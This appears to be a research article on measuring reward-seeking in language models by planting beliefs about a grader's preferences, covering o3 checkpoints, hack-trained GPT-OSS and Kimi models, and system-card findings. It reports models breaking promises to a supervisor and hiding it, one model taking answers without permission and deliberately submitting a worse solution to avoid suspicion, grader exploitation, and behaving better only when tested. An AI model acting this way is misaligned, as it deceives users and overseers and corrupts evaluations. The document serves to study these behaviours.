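Stating the two preferences in the prompt would take far fewer resources than training on documents. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, the full paper on the method, reports that this works when the prompt also instructs a model to please a particular party. Without such an instruction, the results depended heavily on wording. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, with the preferences in the user's message, the grader gaps against two rivals were 19 and 40 points. When the researchers added a short line that made the task look like a test, the gaps fell to −9 and −5. Some models wrote that the conflict might be a trap and then deliberately chose against the grader.

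The prompt and document versions also give different results for o3. With preferences in the prompt, the gaps did not consistently grow during training, and in several comparisons they were larger at the early checkpoint. The researchers think this is because the late checkpoint spends more time reasoning about what a test is for, which makes its choices harder to interpret. It was also worse at following instructions in general. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers already expected reward-seeking to increase, and they count it against the prompt method that it did not show an increase. The conflicting results are a reason to want evidence beyond the document method.

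Planted beliefs could also fail if a model realised they were planted. The researchers searched about 80,000 responses for written doubts about the invented facts and found one clear case, in a model trained to hack. This search would miss doubts the models didn't write down, and more capable models may be better at spotting the false documents.

### Models with known aims

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the company's leadership. On short Python tasks, each version followed the preferences of the party it had been trained to please. In its use of comprehensions, for example, the grader-pleasing version favoured the grader over users by 81 points.

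The results were less clear for the user-pleasing version, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three other sets of programming tasks. The original GPT-OSS already leaned that way, and the training moved the gap towards users on all four sets. The method therefore detected the change correctly even where it wrongly put the grader slightly ahead, so comparisons between versions of a model are more trustworthy than the size of any one gap. If the documents about the grader were more convincing than the others, a gap could also be too large, but the same bias would affect the model before and after training.

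The researchers also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to hack coding tests, and compared them with the originals. This table gives the average grader gap for comprehensions on short Python tasks, across three rivals: users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law.

| Model | Before training on hacks | After training on hacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120b | 33 points | 86 points |
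| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

Redwood had independently formed the impression that GPT-OSS learned to hack more thoroughly than Kimi. Kimi's gap may also be smaller because the researchers used the same documents about OpenAI for both models, and Kimi, which was made by a Chinese company, may not treat OpenAI's grader as its own.

The rise in GPT-OSS is difficult to explain if the model had learned only a collection of hacking tricks. Learning to edit test files wouldn't explain why it wrote its lists differently after reading about the code a grader prefers, and the documents didn't mention any of the hacks from its training. This doesn't necessarily contradict Yudelson and Ivanov, whose versions of the same two models rarely looked hard for new loopholes. A model might respond strongly to what it already believes about a grader but make little effort to find out more.

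### Four checkpoints from o3's training

The main experiment used four checkpoints from a training run of o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The researchers made 36 finetuned copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three aspects of coding style, six pairings of the four parties, and two directions of preference. They tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks. Ten of these sets involved an ethically awkward situation, such as a request to file a compliance report for an airline whose readings all exceeded the legal limit. For this measurement, the researchers scored only the style of the code.

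*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* reports that, averaged over all the tasks, the gap in the grader's favour rose against every rival between the first checkpoint and the last. In each case, the probability of a real rise rounded to 1.000. The gaps changed comparatively little when the documents set two of the other parties against each other, and the probabilities of a rise were 0.62, 0.84 and 0.98. If training had merely made o3 more obedient to any authority it read about, those gaps should have grown as well.

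The rise varied by task. On short Python tasks it was clear against every rival, but on tasks that combined coding with a moral dilemma, the gap between the grader and users more probably fell than rose. Each rate comes from a single finetuned copy, so the probabilities account only for the limited number of responses, not for differences that another round of finetuning might produce. Those differences may be small, since the final rates were all within four points of each other when the researchers repeated one setting five times on a smaller model. But the five copies shared most of their documents, and the o3 result comes from one training run.

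Better memory for the invented facts could also widen the gap. All the checkpoints recalled the facts about equally well when asked directly, but the late checkpoint mentioned them more often during the ten awkward tasks. It did so in about 11% of its longest pieces of reasoning, compared with 1% for the early checkpoint. When the researchers repeated the analysis using only responses that recalled the facts correctly, the average gap still rose. This is some evidence that better memory isn't the whole explanation, but the filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's responses on any of those ten tasks.

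The written reasoning also makes it harder to call the late checkpoint disloyal. The o3 checkpoints mentioned the grader's preferences far more than anyone else's, and almost never those of its rivals. In one example, the late checkpoint recalled that the grader liked single quotation marks but not that the leadership wanted double ones. A model that thinks only of the grader's preference isn't knowingly choosing the grader over its developers. It may even take the preference as a sign of good code, which is the ambiguity that the rival was meant to remove. But a reward-seeker would also tend to think of the grader first. Establishing disloyalty would require cases where the late checkpoint has both preferences in mind.

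### A promise to a supervisor

One of the honesty tests is such a case. The model needs a file-editing tool to finish its coding task. To get the necessary permissions, it must first promise a supervisor that it won't use the tool. It can then keep the promise and admit that it can't finish the task, or break the promise and finish it.

This time, one copy of each checkpoint trained on documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other copy trained on documents with the two preferences swapped. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

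| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Changing the belief roughly doubled the early checkpoint's odds of breaking the promise and multiplied the late checkpoint's odds by about 68. A model with a fixed habit of lying would have lied in both conditions, and one loyal to OpenAI's leadership would have shown the opposite pattern. In one response, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership regarded any broken commitment as a failure, considered whether the grader would pass the work, decided to make the promise and break it, and didn't tell the user.

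Before reading any of the documents, the late checkpoint already broke its promise about as often as the copy with the 87% rate, so the documents did not make an honest model dishonest. Its behaviour changed only when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty. Apollo and OpenAI point out that this kind of honesty could disappear when a model believes that nobody is grading it.

In another test, the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator. The same copies' beliefs about what is rewarded again made a small difference to behaviour for the early checkpoint and a large one for the late checkpoint. These results are less surprising as generalisation than the coding-style results, because the documents described agents in similar dilemmas and which choices earned a reward. But both checkpoints trained on the same documents, so the similarity alone doesn't explain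 why only the late one responded so strongly.

### Changing the name of the reward

The toy environment described earlier, in which a hint of extra reward conflicts with the user's instruction, tests the same tendency with all the relevant information in the prompt. The model responded to what the number in the hint meant, rather than following any conspicuous hint on the assumption that it was there to be used. *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* tested this by changing the number's name. The model pursued a higher number increasingly often as training went on when the prompt called it a "score" or a "grade", but did not pursue it when the prompt called it a "cost" or a "loss".

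The late checkpoint sometimes followed the hint even when the researchers told it, in increasingly emphatic terms, that doing so would be misaligned and that they didn't want this behaviour, so it hadn't simply misunderstood the instruction. It also sometimes followed the hint when told in the prompt that someone would almost certainly check its answer for compliance with the user's instructions.

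The released version of o3, which had been through safety training, followed the hints less than the late checkpoint. The researcher who ran the tests was confident that this was partly because it had learned to recognise tests, since it wrote about tests at length when it declined a hint. A commenter thought safety training had mostly changed the model for the right reasons. Nobody has tried the planted beliefs on the released model, so it is unclear whether safety training weakened the tendency or taught the model when to hide it.

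As with all tests in a prompt, a model can suspect that the hint is part of an experiment. These tests still show the same direction of change as the planted beliefs, although some other prompt tests don't. In a set of five prompt tests by Apollo and OpenAI, the early checkpoint seemed more reward-seeking on two, the late one seemed more so on two, and they tied on the fifth.

### Graders that models don't mention

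A model can also take its grader into account without writing about it. Anthropic has looked for signs of this in its models' activations, the numbers that pass through a network as it works, and publishes the results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. According to Højmark and colleagues' summary of the card for Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026), a monitor of the activations detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. In these episodes, neither the prompt nor the model's writing mentioned grading.

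The card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 followed in June 2026. Digital Applied (2026), a company blog that reviewed the card, gives a figure of about 24% for coding environments where the grader was easy to exploit. In about 6% of episodes, the model seemed to be using its awareness to exploit the grader. Anthropic's researchers also suppressed the internal pattern that represented the grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* notes that this changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward. But the effect was modest. According to Digital Applied, it changed presentation, such as hedging and showy displays of openness, and did not affect the code itself.

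In a related experiment described in the same card, Anthropic suppressed three internal patterns linked to awareness of being tested, using 200 test scenarios. Suppressing one of them made the model write less about being tested and behave worse, for example by accepting claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify. The other two had smaller and less consistent effects. As with the honesty result, good behaviour seems to depend partly on what the model believes about who is watching. This evidence is weaker, because suppressing unrelated patterns sometimes changed the amount of misbehaviour by a comparable amount, so some of the effect could come simply from disturbing the network.

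The April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes more deliberate behaviour. In one example Anthropic gives of the model hiding wrongdoing, it obtained the correct answers without permission, then covered this up by submitting a solution it had made worse on purpose, because a perfect score might look suspicious to anyone who checked. The model was certainly reasoning about a grader, but it was also managing the risk of getting caught, since a model that wanted only the highest score would have submitted the perfect solution.

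A model can know about a grader without working for its approval. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), a study of what happens when training rewards misbehaviour, records separately whether a model's reasoning mentions a grader, gives the grader as a reason for the answer, and shows suspicion of a test. Most of the system-card findings concern awareness, whereas the experiments with planted beliefs measure how awareness affects what a model does.

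### Approval, reward and the can-binning robot

The results are strong evidence against the view that reinforcement learning leaves a language model with only habits tied to particular tasks. A habit of writing for-loops, or of finishing the job whatever it takes, wouldn't depend on invented facts about a grader. The early and late checkpoints of o3 also had the same pretraining, so something after pretraining must have widened the gap. The model got the idea of a grader from pretraining, and reinforcement learning seems to have made that idea influence its behaviour more.

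These results don't show whether approval is an end or a means, since either motive would lead a model to write comprehensions for a grader that likes them. If the model believed that a grade would have no further consequences, it would want the grade only if approval was an end. Apollo and OpenAI did not give the model that belief. In the toy environment, the researcher doubted that o3 would give usable answers to questions about such cases, because almost any mention of reward led it to reason at length about what the experimenters wanted it to think.

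The results are also compatible with both kinds of agent. A reward maximiser would use comprehensions because it predicted that they would bring more reward. A current-value planner could also use them if its learned evaluator assigned value to a grader's approval. The can-binning robot didn't change its plans when it learned about the reward button, but if it had valued approval, it would have switched to newspapers as soon as someone told it that the grader preferred them. That switch would have required a new belief about how to get approval, but no change in its values. The late o3 checkpoint clearly differs from a robot that cares only about cans, but its quick response to new information doesn't establish that it was forecasting reward.

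An experiment could tell these agents apart only by separating the grader's approval from the reward signal. For example, after the grader rejected its work, a model might learn that it could overwrite the stored grade. Doing so would benefit a model that valued the number itself, but not one that valued the grader's approval.

Turner's prediction about reward optimisers also depends on cases like this, and the new results do not refute it. The 87% rate of broken promises is above his 70% threshold, but those models broke their promises to complete the task, whereas his criterion requires a model to give up the task for the reward. In the tests of coding style, a model could do the task well whichever party it pleased. The toy environment comes closer to meeting his criterion, because the model disobeys the user to get a higher score, but it involves one trivial task and Turner asks for a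 diverse range.

His condition about the cause is closer to being met, because the o3 checkpoints came from ordinary capabilities training and the planted documents described what graders reward without telling the model to seek it. His condition about tampering is no closer to being met. On tests that invited reward-seeking, the o3 checkpoints searched for grading scripts or other traces of the grader in about a quarter to a third of cases where they had the tools to do so. But finding out what a grader checks only helps a model satisfy it, and doesn't change the mechanism that delivers the reward.
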